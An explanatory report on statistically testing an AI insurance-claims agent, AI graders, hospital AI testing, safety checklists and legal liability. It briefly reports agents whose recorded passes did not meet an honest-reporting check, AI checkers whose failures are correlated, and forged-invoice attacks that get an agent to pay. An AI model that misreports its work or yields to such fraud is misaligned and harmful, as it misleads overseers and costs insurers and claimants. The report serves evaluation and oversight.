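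That second figure is fairly high. If every task had the same 66.5% chance of success on each run, almost none would succeed 20 times in a row. Opus 5 must therefore be very dependable on some tasks and poor on others. An insurer that knew which claims the agent handles dependably could give it only those.

Car insurance was the hardest of the five fields, with an average success rate of 33% across 14 models, compared with 59% for retail. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 69% of the time in retail and 8% in car insurance. An insurer can therefore learn very little from an integrator's advertised record with online shops.

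The most consistent model can also change with the task. On the software tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. On the audit tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single runs and passed all eight runs 44% of the time, compared with 44% and 13% for GPT-6 Astra. A single model's consistency can vary too, and Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. A supplier's brochure therefore needs to name the task next to any consistency score.

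Even a recorded pass may be weak evidence that an agent is reliable. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined 84 passes by five agents on professional tasks. Only 19 met all four of their conditions: the benchmark's own grader gave the same result again, the agent had worked out its answer, it had reported honestly on what it did, and the result was stable over five runs.

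### What 300 claims without a mistake can show

Suppose the insurer runs 300 randomly chosen old claims through the agent and finds no mistakes. The agent's true error rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper limit because any higher rate would produce at least one mistake in more than 95% of such tests.

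For a test of *n* independent cases with no failures, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*:

| Claims tested, all correct | 95% upper limit | Possible wrong decisions among 20,000 claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

IMDA's rule of thumb is to test at least 30 cases for a narrow topic. Testing 30 cases (first row) will reveal a common fault but can't rule out 1,900 wrong decisions a year.

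The insurer's own limit is five wrongful refusals per 1,000 valid claims, or 0.5%. It could show that the agent meets this limit by testing it on 600 valid claims and finding no wrongful refusals, but a good agent could easily fail that test. An agent that wrongly refuses only 0.1% of valid claims has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 600. With a larger test of about 1,550 valid claims, the insurer could accept up to three wrongful refusals and still show that the rate is below 0.5%. The agent with the 0.1% rate would pass this larger test 93% of the time.

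The insurer must fix both the pass mark and the number of claims before testing starts. If it starts with 600 claims, sees one failure and keeps adding claims until the figures look acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Establishing the correct answers takes the most work. If two handlers each spend ten minutes deciding every test claim, 300 claims take 100 hours and 3,000 take 1,000 hours. A trial in which handlers still make every decision provides cases with less extra work, because they would be deciding those claims anyway. The insurer would receive about 5,000 claims in three months. Handlers would need to decide each claim before seeing the agent's recommendation, because otherwise they might simply agree with it.

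### Rare claims and long chains of steps

The 1% limit applies to the average error rate across all kinds of claim. Suppose 5% of claims involve a chain of causes, such as a storm, a fallen tree and a broken pipe. A random sample of 300 claims would include about 15 of them. Even if the agent decides all 15 correctly, the upper limit on its error rate for that type is 18%. The insurer receives about 1,000 such claims a year, so the agent could get 180 of them wrong after making no mistakes in the test.

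Getting the limit for complicated claims down to 1% takes 300 of them. Only 5% of the insurer's claims are complicated, so it would have to draw about 6,000 at random to find that many. It should instead select them from the archive, then weight the results by each type's share of all claims. If the agent makes no mistakes on 300 ordinary claims and nine on 300 complicated ones (3%), its error rate in the test is 1.5%, but the estimate for all claims is 5% of 3%, or 0.15%.

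Small errors also add up over a long task, as in the ten-step example from OpenAI's 2023 paper. If a claim takes 20 independent steps and each works 99% of the time, the agent would complete only 82% of claims. For the agent to complete 99%, each step would have to work about 99.95% of the time.

Failures at different steps are often linked. If one blurred photograph causes failures at several steps, they will cluster on the same claims, and the agent will complete more than 82% of claims. But when one agent checks another, linked failures let more errors through. Two agents that each miss 1% of errors would together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated. If the second misses half of the errors that get past the first, they miss one in 200. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. The insurer should therefore test whole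 claims from start to finish, and treat any figure it gets by multiplying the success rates of individual steps as a rough guess.

### Running the same claim five times

Running 60 claims five times each gives less information than running 300 different claims once each. If the agent misreads a policy clause in the first run, it will probably misread it again in the other four.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if two runs of the same claim are no more alike than runs of different claims, and 1 if all runs of a claim give the same result. The number of independent tests that the runs are worth is

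*runs ÷ (1 + (runs per claim − 1) × correlation)*

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs count as 300 ÷ 3 = 100 independent tests, and the upper limit after a perfect result is 3% instead of 1%. With a correlation of 1, they count as only 60 tests and the limit is 5%. The correlation can't be estimated from a perfect result because there are no failures, so the cautious choice is to count only the 60 different claims. When there are failures, the insurer can follow Li and colleagues, who kept all 20 runs of a task together when they calculated their margins of error.

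Variations on a claim usually give more information than exact repeats. Kelly and colleagues used groups of four similar questions, and the correlation within groups was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the best 12 models. At those correlations, 300 variations in groups of four would give about as much information as 190 to 240 independent tests. The correlation for insurance claims could be quite different, because the questions in that study were short and easy.

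The insurer still needs repeated runs to learn whether the agent treats the same claim the same way twice. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains that the precision of a score depends on both the number of tasks and the number of runs per task. The insurer could spend most of its effort on different claims and run perhaps 50 of them five times each.

Comparing set-ups of an agent also takes repeated runs, because a small difference in scores may be luck. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates how many runs each set-up needs before its average score is dependable, using a common threshold for dependability of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four runs are enough if half of the variation in scores comes from real differences between set-ups, but 16 are needed if only a fifth does.

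### When the grader is wrong

All the results so far depend on someone being able to tell a good decision from a bad one. If an AI model does the grading, it can make mistakes more often than the agent it grades.

If an agent writes 1,000 refusal letters and ten are wrong, a grader that catches 80% of bad letters will flag eight of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of good letters, it will flag about 20 of the other 990. The grader will therefore report about 28 failures, or 2.8%, when the true rate is 1%, and most of the letters it flags will be good ones.

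Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians worked out in 1978. For a failure rate, it is

*true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)*

Here that gives (2.78% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 1%. People find the two rates by grading a sample of the same outputs by hand. The correction still works if the share of bad letters differs between the test and the sample, as long as the grader's two rates stay the same.

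For rare failures, the correction needs very precise estimates of the AI grader's error rates. If the false-flag rate were 1.5%, the corrected failure rate would be 1.6% instead of 1%, and if it were 2.5%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.4%. Measuring the false-flag rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 good letters graded by hand, and with that much hand grading the insurer might as well not use the AI grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected figures can be unstable when the hand-graded sample is small, and biased when the sample differs from the outputs in the real test.

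A better plan for the insurer is to have handlers read all 28 letters the grader flags, of which they would find eight to be wrong. Dividing eight by the grader's catch rate of 80% allows for the bad letters it missed and gives an estimate of ten. This method is much less sensitive to error. If the catch rate came from a trial in which the grader found 40 of 50 known bad letters, its margin of error would run from about 67% to 89%, which would put the estimate between nine and 12 bad letters. That range doesn't allow for luck in which letters were tested.

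Li and colleagues' experience suggests that it is worth reading the messages that AI checkers flag. They used two AI models to check whether their simulated customers were making up facts, and had the models debate any disagreements. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged messages and 60 cleared ones. Both agreed with the models on all 60 cleared messages, but one confirmed only 32 of the flagged messages and the other only 30.

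### What the supplier's tests are worth

Suppose the integrator has tested its agent on 5,000 claims from other insurers without a mistake. The insurer could count each of these tests as a fraction of a test on its own claims. At one tenth, they count as 500. Adding the insurer's own 300 perfect tests makes 800, and the upper limit on the error rate falls from 1% to just under 0.4%, or about 75 wrong decisions a year. Statisticians who combine old and new medical trials sometimes use a similar method, called a power prior.

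The arithmetic doesn't show that one tenth is the right fraction. The integrator wants the credit, so it should have to justify the figure. The best evidence would be a record of how well its past results predicted what other insurers found with their own claims. Without such a record, the insurer has no good reason to choose a tenth over zero. The insurer should make the final choice before seeing any local results, since a manager who wants to buy the agent could otherwise pick whatever fraction gives a pass.

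The combined calculation can understate the error rate if the insurer's claims differ from the integrator's. Suppose the agent never fails on the integrator's claims but gets 0.8% of the insurer's wrong because of an unusual policy clause. It would have a 9% chance of getting 300 local claims right, and the calculation would then put the limit below 0.4%, half the true rate. The discount treats the supplier's tests as weaker evidence about the insurer's claims, but they may contain no evidence about that clause.

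A very large supplier test can also outweigh the local one. At a weight of one tenth, 50,000 perfect tests would count as 5,000 and lower the limit to 0.06%, even if they were nothing like the insurer's claims. The insurer could guard against this by never letting the supplier's tests count for more than its own, and by counting them only towards the types of claim they covered, so that 5,000 tests on burst pipes would not count towards storm damage. It should also always check the limit without the supplier's tests.

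Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) take a similar position, without suggesting a fraction, in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft from a group that includes the AI benchmarking non-profit MLCommons. They say that a strong result from a supplier can reduce the evidence a bank or insurer has to produce itself, but can't replace a test of the agent in its own setting. They want each result to come with an account of how closely the test matched real use, including the agent's tools, data, policies and access permissions. An integrator that can't make that comparison has no basis for reducing its own testing.

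### Attackers and rare disasters

These calculations don't work for deliberate fraud, because fraudsters don't choose their methods at random. If three of 500 forged invoices trigger a payment, the failure rate is 0.6%, but a criminal who discovers one of those three tricks will use it again and tell others. The useful result is the list of tricks that worked, and the insurer should want all of them fixed.

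Some accidents are also too rare to measure. A fault that makes the agent email hundreds of claimants' bank details to a stranger might happen once in 100,000 claims, or about once every five years at this insurer. Ruling out a rate that high would take 300,000 claims without an incident, which is 15 years of work, and the agent would have changed many times by then.

The insurer has to deal with such harms by limiting what the agent can do. If the agent can open only one customer's file at a time, it can't send out hundreds. Payments can be limited too. With about 80 claims each working day and a limit of $2,000 per claim, a fault that paid the maximum every time would cost up to $160,000 a day. A rule in the payment system that stops all payments once the day's total reaches $40,000 would cut that loss by three quarters, however likely the fault was. The insurer can test the rule by trying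 to exceed the limit, and ordinary software with a fixed rule is much easier to check than a language model.

### What the supplier's kit should calculate

A claims manager shouldn't need to know any of these formulas. The integrator's test kit can do the arithmetic and present the results in claims per year. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting 95% intervals, splitting results by type of scenario, keeping results from deliberately difficult tests out of the average, and stating how often an AI grader agrees with people. For the insurer, the kit's report could look like this:

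| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of failure | Refusing a valid claim, or paying the wrong amount or person |
| Failures and cases, by type of claim | Ordinary: 0 of 285. Chain of causes: 0 of 15 |
| 95% upper limit, overall and by type | 1% overall, or 200 claims a year. Chain of causes: 18%, or 180 claims a year |
| Claims passed to a handler | 36 of 300 |
| Different claims, and runs of each | 300 claims, of which 50 had five runs |
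| Claims with the same decision in every run | 47 of 50 |
| AI grader's results against people's | Caught 40 of 50 bad letters and wrongly flagged 4 of 200 good ones |
| Limit with and without the supplier's tests | 0.4% with 5,000 tests counted at one tenth, 1% without |
| Attacks that worked | A description of each one, outside the average |
| Serious failures | A description of each one, however rare |

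Like IMDA, Hsu and colleagues want organisations to set minimum results before any test runs begin. The kit could enforce this by asking for these minimums first and locking them.

The kit should also calculate how many cases the insurer needs to test. The insurer would enter its limit of 0.5% and how many failures it will allow for bad luck. If it allows up to three wrongful refusals, the kit would show that it needs about 1,550 valid claims, plus extra cases for each rare type. An insurer with only 900 suitable claims on file could then plan a longer trial, or keep handlers reading every refusal, before spending weeks on a test too small to show whether the failure rate is within the limit.

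## Can customers do the testing, and do checklists change what they do?

A checklist or test kit can fail in two ways. Customers may lack the skill, data or money to use it, or they may complete every step and then launch the product they would have launched anyway. Surveys of hospitals and software companies document the first problem fairly well. The best evidence on the second comes from surgery, where researchers have counted deaths before and after hospitals adopted a checklist.

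### Hospitals that test on their own patients

In 2023 the American Hospital Association asked hospitals what share of their predictive models they had evaluated on their own data. Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and colleagues analysed the answers of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used such models, according to McDill's *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (2025). Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients than for others.

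In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy, and 71% had tested all or most of them. For bias, the figures were 74% and 57%. The share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models was up from 2023, when it was 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias.

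*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models ran outside their electronic records. About a third of the hospitals did none of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) for most of their models.

Hardly any hospitals reported doing no testing. The Association asked the person who knew most about each hospital's IT to fill in the 2024 survey, but 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had tested them for bias.

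Chang and colleagues also compared types of hospital:

| Hospitals that tested all or most models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a group of hospitals | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% |
| At least 400 beds | 65% | 74% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Uses the market-leading records supplier | 69% | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another records supplier | 53% | 52% | 45% |

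Belonging to a hospital group seems to matter more than a hospital's size, perhaps because a small hospital can use the group's data scientists. The gap in accuracy testing between group members and independent hospitals grew from 22 percentage points to 35 in a year. An insurer with no AI testers is in much the same position as an independent hospital, and a trade association could provide shared staff.

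Hospitals that built their own models were also more likely to test them. Nong's team thought this was because the two jobs take similar skills, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. So the hospitals that depend most on a supplier's figures are among the least likely to check them. Hospitals using models to predict risks to inpatients tested more than those using them to automate billing. The researchers suspected that people wrongly see administrative tools as less risky. An insurer could make the same mistake with a claims agent, which handles paperwork but whose errors can leave a household paying for a new ceiling.

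Money and staff don't guarantee good testing either. Before the survey, Nong interviewed people at 13 academic medical centres. Some centres had a committee that reviewed every AI tool, while others left the decision to one person, and only four described any check for fairness. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025), Nong says that poorer hospitals have "two bad choices": use tools they can't validate, or do without AI that might help their patients. Nong suggests creating centres like the regional ones that once helped such hospitals install electronic records.

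These surveys probably make hospitals' testing look better than it is. Only about half of the hospitals invited responded in 2024, and one that checked 50 patients in a spreadsheet could give the same answer as one that ran a proper study. The figures also mostly cover older kinds of AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that the share of hospitals using generative AI, the kind that writes text, rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. It didn't measure testing, so it's unclear whether testing has kept up.

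### Companies that build with language models

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that even among teams that build AI agents, many had no benchmark for them. Of the 20 teams interviewed, all with agents in real use or in pilots, 15 had none and relied on user feedback, monitoring, or comparing two versions in live use.

Among the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% had people check the agent's outputs and 52% used an AI grader. Many used both. Only 39% of respondents compared their agent with whatever it would replace, such as existing software or human workers.

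People checking outputs can stop individual mistakes, but without a saved set of tests to rerun, a company will struggle to tell whether an update has made its agent worse. A smaller survey suggests this problem is common. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports that 17 of 27 AI product companies had little confidence that model updates improved their products. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging the product, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. The paper also presents a new benchmark for agents, which gave its authors a reason to emphasise weaknesses in companies' testing.

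Neither survey used a random sample. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their professional contacts and warn against treating their percentages as estimates for the whole industry. But people who attend events about building agents are probably better at testing than most, so a typical customer may well do less testing.

The interviewed teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling examples because no public data existed. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get approval from health insurers, learns of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Four of the five teams that had a benchmark built it from material they already had, such as support tickets and logs.

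An insurer with years of settled claims has plenty of material for a test. Its handlers would need roughly 520 hours, or 13 weeks' work for one person, to decide the 1,550 or so valid claims needed to check its refusal limit. A company with 20,000 claims a year can probably spare the time once, though perhaps not for every monthly update. It mainly lacks someone who knows how to set up the test, and a supplier's kit could help with that.

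### What Epic's testing software does

In May 2024 Epic, which made the sepsis model whose results varied so much between hospitals, released Seismometer, free software that hospitals can use to test AI on their own patients. It works with predictive models from Epic and other companies.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis. At the chosen threshold it flags 120 patients, including 30 of the 50. Seismometer would calculate:

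| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | What share of the sepsis cases did the model flag? | 30 of 50, or 60% |
| Specificity | What share of the other patients did it leave alone? | 860 of 950, or 91% |
| Positive predictive value | What share of flagged patients had sepsis? | 30 of 120, or 25% |
| Negative predictive value | What share of unflagged patients did not have it? | 860 of 880, or 98% |
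| Flag rate | What share of all patients did it flag? | 120 of 1,000, or 12% |

The tool can repeat the calculations for each threshold and group of patients. If the model caught 27 of 40 cases among English speakers and 3 of 10 among everyone else, its sensitivity would be 60% overall, but 68% for English speakers and 30% for the others. Other screens show how long before an event the model raised its alert, and how often treatments and outcomes followed.

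All this is useful and would be tedious to program from scratch, but the hospital has to supply the data. Epic's *Getting Started* calls for a table of predictions, with the time of each, and a table of what then happened to each patient. A configuration file specifies which columns to use, which groups to compare and which outcome counts as the truth. The model's developer should provide much of that file. The analysis runs in notebooks written in the programming language Python, so a hospital without a data scientist may struggle to begin.

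The customer also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Epic's sample table lists "SEP-3" and "CDC" for the same patient, apparently two different definitions of sepsis. The hospital has to choose one, and its choice can change the model's score. The insurer would have to make a similar choice about what counts as a valid claim.

There is little evidence of hospitals using Seismometer, Epic's open-source software for testing AI models. Gamble, in *Epic's Open-Source Tool Designed to Help Evaluate AI Models*, summarises a news report that Michigan Medicine used it to check its sepsis model. Michigan was already testing that model well before Seismometer existed, so we can learn little from this about hospitals that had never done any testing. When Epic released the software, Duke Health and the University of Wisconsin's health system planned to study how well it worked for local testing,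 according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*. Some people in the industry thought Epic had a conflict of interest because it would supply the test for its own products. At launch, the software couldn't test generative AI.

Accuracy testing rose from 69% to 80% among customers of Epic, the market leader in hospital records, but Epic's Seismometer software is unlikely to be the cause. The 2024 survey ran from April to September and the software came out that May, which left little time to install it, let alone test most of a hospital's models. Epic's customers may also be richer than other hospitals or more often part of a group.

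### Two surgical checklists, or the same one twice

Surgical teams go through the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) covers the use of a checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Manila and a district hospital in Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers 101 hospitals after the province began to require public reporting of checklist use.

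| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Ontario's small fall in deaths could have been due to chance. The results fit anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they rule out an improvement as large as the one in the eight hospitals, where the death rate nearly halved.

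One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals introduced the form without changing how their teams worked. Their very high compliance figures were self-reported. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in a 2014 editorial that checklists work only when staff carry out the steps, and that this takes training, local leadership and time. In the first study, each hospital had a local team to introduce the checklist, and observers recorded whether staff took six basic safety steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%.

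But the first study may have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement, and staff who know someone is watching may take more care. Ontario's patients also already had a lower risk of dying, so there was less room for improvement.

A Norwegian trial dealt with some of these problems. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) randomly chose the order in which surgical specialties at two hospitals began using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the fall in deaths, from 1.6% to 1.0%, could have been due to chance. The trial makes it hard to argue that the checklist never works. But a supplier that cites surgery as proof that its own checklist will work still has to explain why its customers would behave like the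 Norwegian hospitals rather than Ontario's.

### Checklists for AI

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI fairness checklist designed with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. At many of the companies, fairness depended on individuals who cared about it and took a professional risk when they slowed a product down. A checklist could give those people an official reason to raise a problem.

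The practitioners also worried that a list of yes-or-no questions would turn hard judgements into a formality. They wanted discussion prompts that fitted into their existing work, and they needed support from their managers. This is good evidence of what staff want from a checklist, but it doesn't show that using one makes products fairer.

A little evidence suggests that documents can change what people notice. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) gave 23 participants a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while working with it. The 11 who also received a datasheet, a standard description of how the data came about, mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. But the study was small and involved no product launch, so it did not test whether participants would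 delay a release because of a problem, which is harder than noticing one.

Nobody appears to have published a trial that gave an AI checklist to some customers and not to others, and then counted failures in actual use.

### Box-ticking and the power to stop

Critics can cite Ontario as a warning that once a form is compulsory, people learn to fill it in, and the completed form then looks like evidence of safety.

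Supporters reply that results depend on how the checklist is designed and whether somebody can stop the work. The example they cite most is a programme in Michigan's intensive care units, which Pronovost, Needham and colleagues described in 2006 in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*. Doctors had five steps to follow when inserting a catheter into a large vein, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped one. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months.

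The programme also brought training, carts stocked with the right supplies and regular reports on infections, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the nurses' power to stop a procedure. Infections also fell when England ran a similar programme, but units that had not yet joined were already improving. The supporters' reply is plausible and fits the Norwegian result better than the claim that checklists are always useless, but applying it to AI is still a guess.

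Acting on the guess would take the insurer very little effort. It could give the final decision to someone who won't be blamed for a late launch, such as the head of complaints, and write down beforehand which results would stop the agent. If wrongful refusals were eight per 1,000 against a limit of five, that person could keep the agent switched off without having to persuade the sales department.

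### A trial that would settle it

An integrator with 500 customers could find out whether its aids work by giving them to customers at random. Suppose 105 insurers are about to start using the same version of a claims agent. A third receive only the usual product documents. Another third also get a checklist and test kit. The rest get all of this and agree in advance which results will stop the launch and who can enforce that.

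The researchers could plant the same ten faults, such as a missing hospital exception or a weakness to forged invoices, in every insurer's test copy. They would count how many each insurer finds before launch, then remove all ten. Without planted faults, the number each insurer reports would be a poor measure, because those with a kit will look harder and find more.

After launch, outside auditors would look for wrongful refusals that had reached households, without knowing what each insurer had received. They would need to reread only the refusals. If nine in ten claims are valid, a batch of about 550 claims contains 500 valid ones and produces perhaps 65 refusals. Across all 105 insurers, that makes about 6,800 refusals, which would take about 1,100 hours to reread at ten minutes each.

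With 35 insurers in each group, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful refusals from 20 to 12 per 1,000 valid claims. This assumes that insurers' true rates typically differ from their group's average by about 10 per 1,000. Detecting a smaller fall would require more insurers.

If insurers with the kit found no more of the planted faults than the others, the kit would have failed at its first purpose. If they found more but sent out as many wrongful refusals, they would be testing without acting on the results, as critics of checklists expect. If only the third group had a lower rate of wrongful refusals, that would suggest that the power to stop a launch matters more than the form. The integrator could give the kit to the remaining insurers after six months, so none would go without it for long.

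## Who answers in law and contract when an evaluation missed a failure

Even a careful test misses some faults. Suppose the insurer's claims agent passes every test, but a year after launch the insurer discovers that the agent has refused 40 people who had extra time to claim because they were in hospital. The insurer still owes those households their money, because its policy is a contract with them. It also has to reread a year of refusals, compensate people who borrowed money to fix a ceiling, and perhaps pay a fine.

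The insurer will want the integrator to share those costs, and the integrator will want the same from the model's developer. How much either can recover depends largely on their contracts. Laws on AI, products and consumer protection add some duties that a contract can't remove.

### What the suppliers' terms cover

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to evaluate whether outputs suit their use and where a person should review them. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement made customers "solely responsible" for the same judgement. OpenAI has since replaced it with a version dated January 2026. The new version still limits OpenAI's liability and covers customers against intellectual property claims, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

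| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether outputs suit the task | The customer | The customer (2025 version) |
| What the supplier won't promise | That outputs are accurate or fit for a particular purpose | That outputs are accurate or meet the customer's requirements |
| Lawsuits by outsiders that the supplier covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
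| Most the customer can normally recover for other losses | Its fees for the past 12 months | Its fees for the past 12 months |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. The developer might pay if the agent copied a page of a book into a letter and the publisher sued, but it wouldn't pay if the letter wrongly refused a valid claim. Even the intellectual property cover has gaps. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its service with other companies' technology, which integrators routinely do.

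The insurer's contract is with the integrator, which can't easily offer generous terms when it gets so little protection from the developer. Suppose the insurer pays the integrator $100,000 a year, and their contract also limits damages to a year's fees. If a fault led to $160,000 of wrong payments in one day, the insurer would bear at least $60,000 of that itself.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make customers responsible for the actions of OpenAI's own agent features and for any transactions these agents make. Customers must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". This requirement is sensible, but customers have to work out how much oversight is appropriate.

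Customers can also lose protection by breaking a supplier's rules. In October 2025 OpenAI revised its usage policies to bar customers from automating high-stakes insurance decisions without human review. Under the 2025 agreement, a customer that broke the rules had to cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider sued over the breach. It is unclear whether a $900 claim for a burst pipe counts as high-stakes, so an integrator should get a clear answer before it lets an agent refuse claims by itself.

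### When a checklist decides who pays

Microsoft already attaches legal consequences to a checklist. It promises to defend business customers against certain intellectual property claims over AI outputs. *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* extends that promise to services whose instructions or safety systems customers can configure only if the customer has put the required safeguards in place. According to SAMexpert, a software-licensing consultancy, these customers must now follow the published safeguards even if they leave the default settings unchanged.

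An integrator could make a similar promise about wrong payments. For example, it could cover losses from forged invoices as long as the insurer keeps its $2,000 limit switched on and pays only accounts that policyholders have named. The insurer would then have a financial reason to follow the conditions of use, and the integrator would have a reason to write conditions that work.

Fact sheets might also create contractual promises. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation "in all material respects". Suppose an integrator gives the same warranty, and its documentation puts wrongful refusals at no more than 22 per 1,000 valid claims. If the insurer keeps to the stated conditions and finds 60 per 1,000, it could argue that the integrator broke the contract. No court appears to have decided whether a published AI test result counts as such a promise.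 The insurer can avoid a dispute over this by attaching the fact sheet to the contract and having the integrator warrant the figure.

### The EU AI Act, from developer to customer

The EU AI Act divides duties between AI suppliers and customers in more detail than any other law. Most of these duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or set prices for life and health insurance. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include settling home-insurance claims, so the high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to the insurer's agent.

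Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Annex XII sets out the minimum, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, licence, and the type and origin of its training data. It doesn't expressly require test results, so a developer could supply every listed item without giving an integrator a failure rate. The integrator could still argue that it wasn't given enough information to understand the model's limits.

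The integrator comes next. If its product is high-risk, the integrator is normally the "provider" of the system and must write instructions for use under Article 13. These have to cover:

- what the system is for
- the accuracy the provider tested and what could reduce it
- known risks, including those from foreseeable misuse
- how people should oversee the system
- maintenance, including software updates

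This resembles a fact sheet and a set of conditions of use in one document.

Article 26 then requires the customer to follow the provider's instructions, arrange proper human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months (Teichmann, 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*). The customer must also stop using a system that poses a risk. Instructions that might otherwise have been advice therefore become legal duties. If the integrator tells a life insurer to have staff check every unusually high premium and the insurer doesn't, the insurer may have broken the law as well as the contract.

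But an integrator can't meet its own duties just by writing "check everything", because Article 14 requires it to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively.

Under Article 25, a customer can also become the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An insurer that bought a general office assistant and used it to set life-insurance premiums would take on the provider's duties for that system. The original supplier would normally have to cooperate and share information, but it wouldn't have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. A sentence to that effect in a fact sheet could therefore leave the customer with the provider's duties but little of the supplier's evidence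 about the system.

Further training raises a similar problem. Teichmann wants urgent guidance on when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission gave a partial answer in July 2025. As a rough test, a company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Few integrators would use that much. But the test doesn't settle whether a smaller change counts as a substantial modification of a high-risk system.

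*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines how this division might work in practice for a hiring system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and produce shortlists. The researchers worked on the system's design with a bank's software and compliance teams, and turned the Act's requirements into a checklist of questions for the company building it. That company is responsible for the finished product's compliance, but the model's developer may hold information it needs to answer the questions. Without that information, the employer may struggle to oversee a system that even its supplier can't fully explain.

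Nobody has tested the high-risk duties in court, because they don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and life insurance. For AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025.

### Product liability in Europe

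The EU's revised Product Liability Directive requires a manufacturer to compensate anyone injured by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date.

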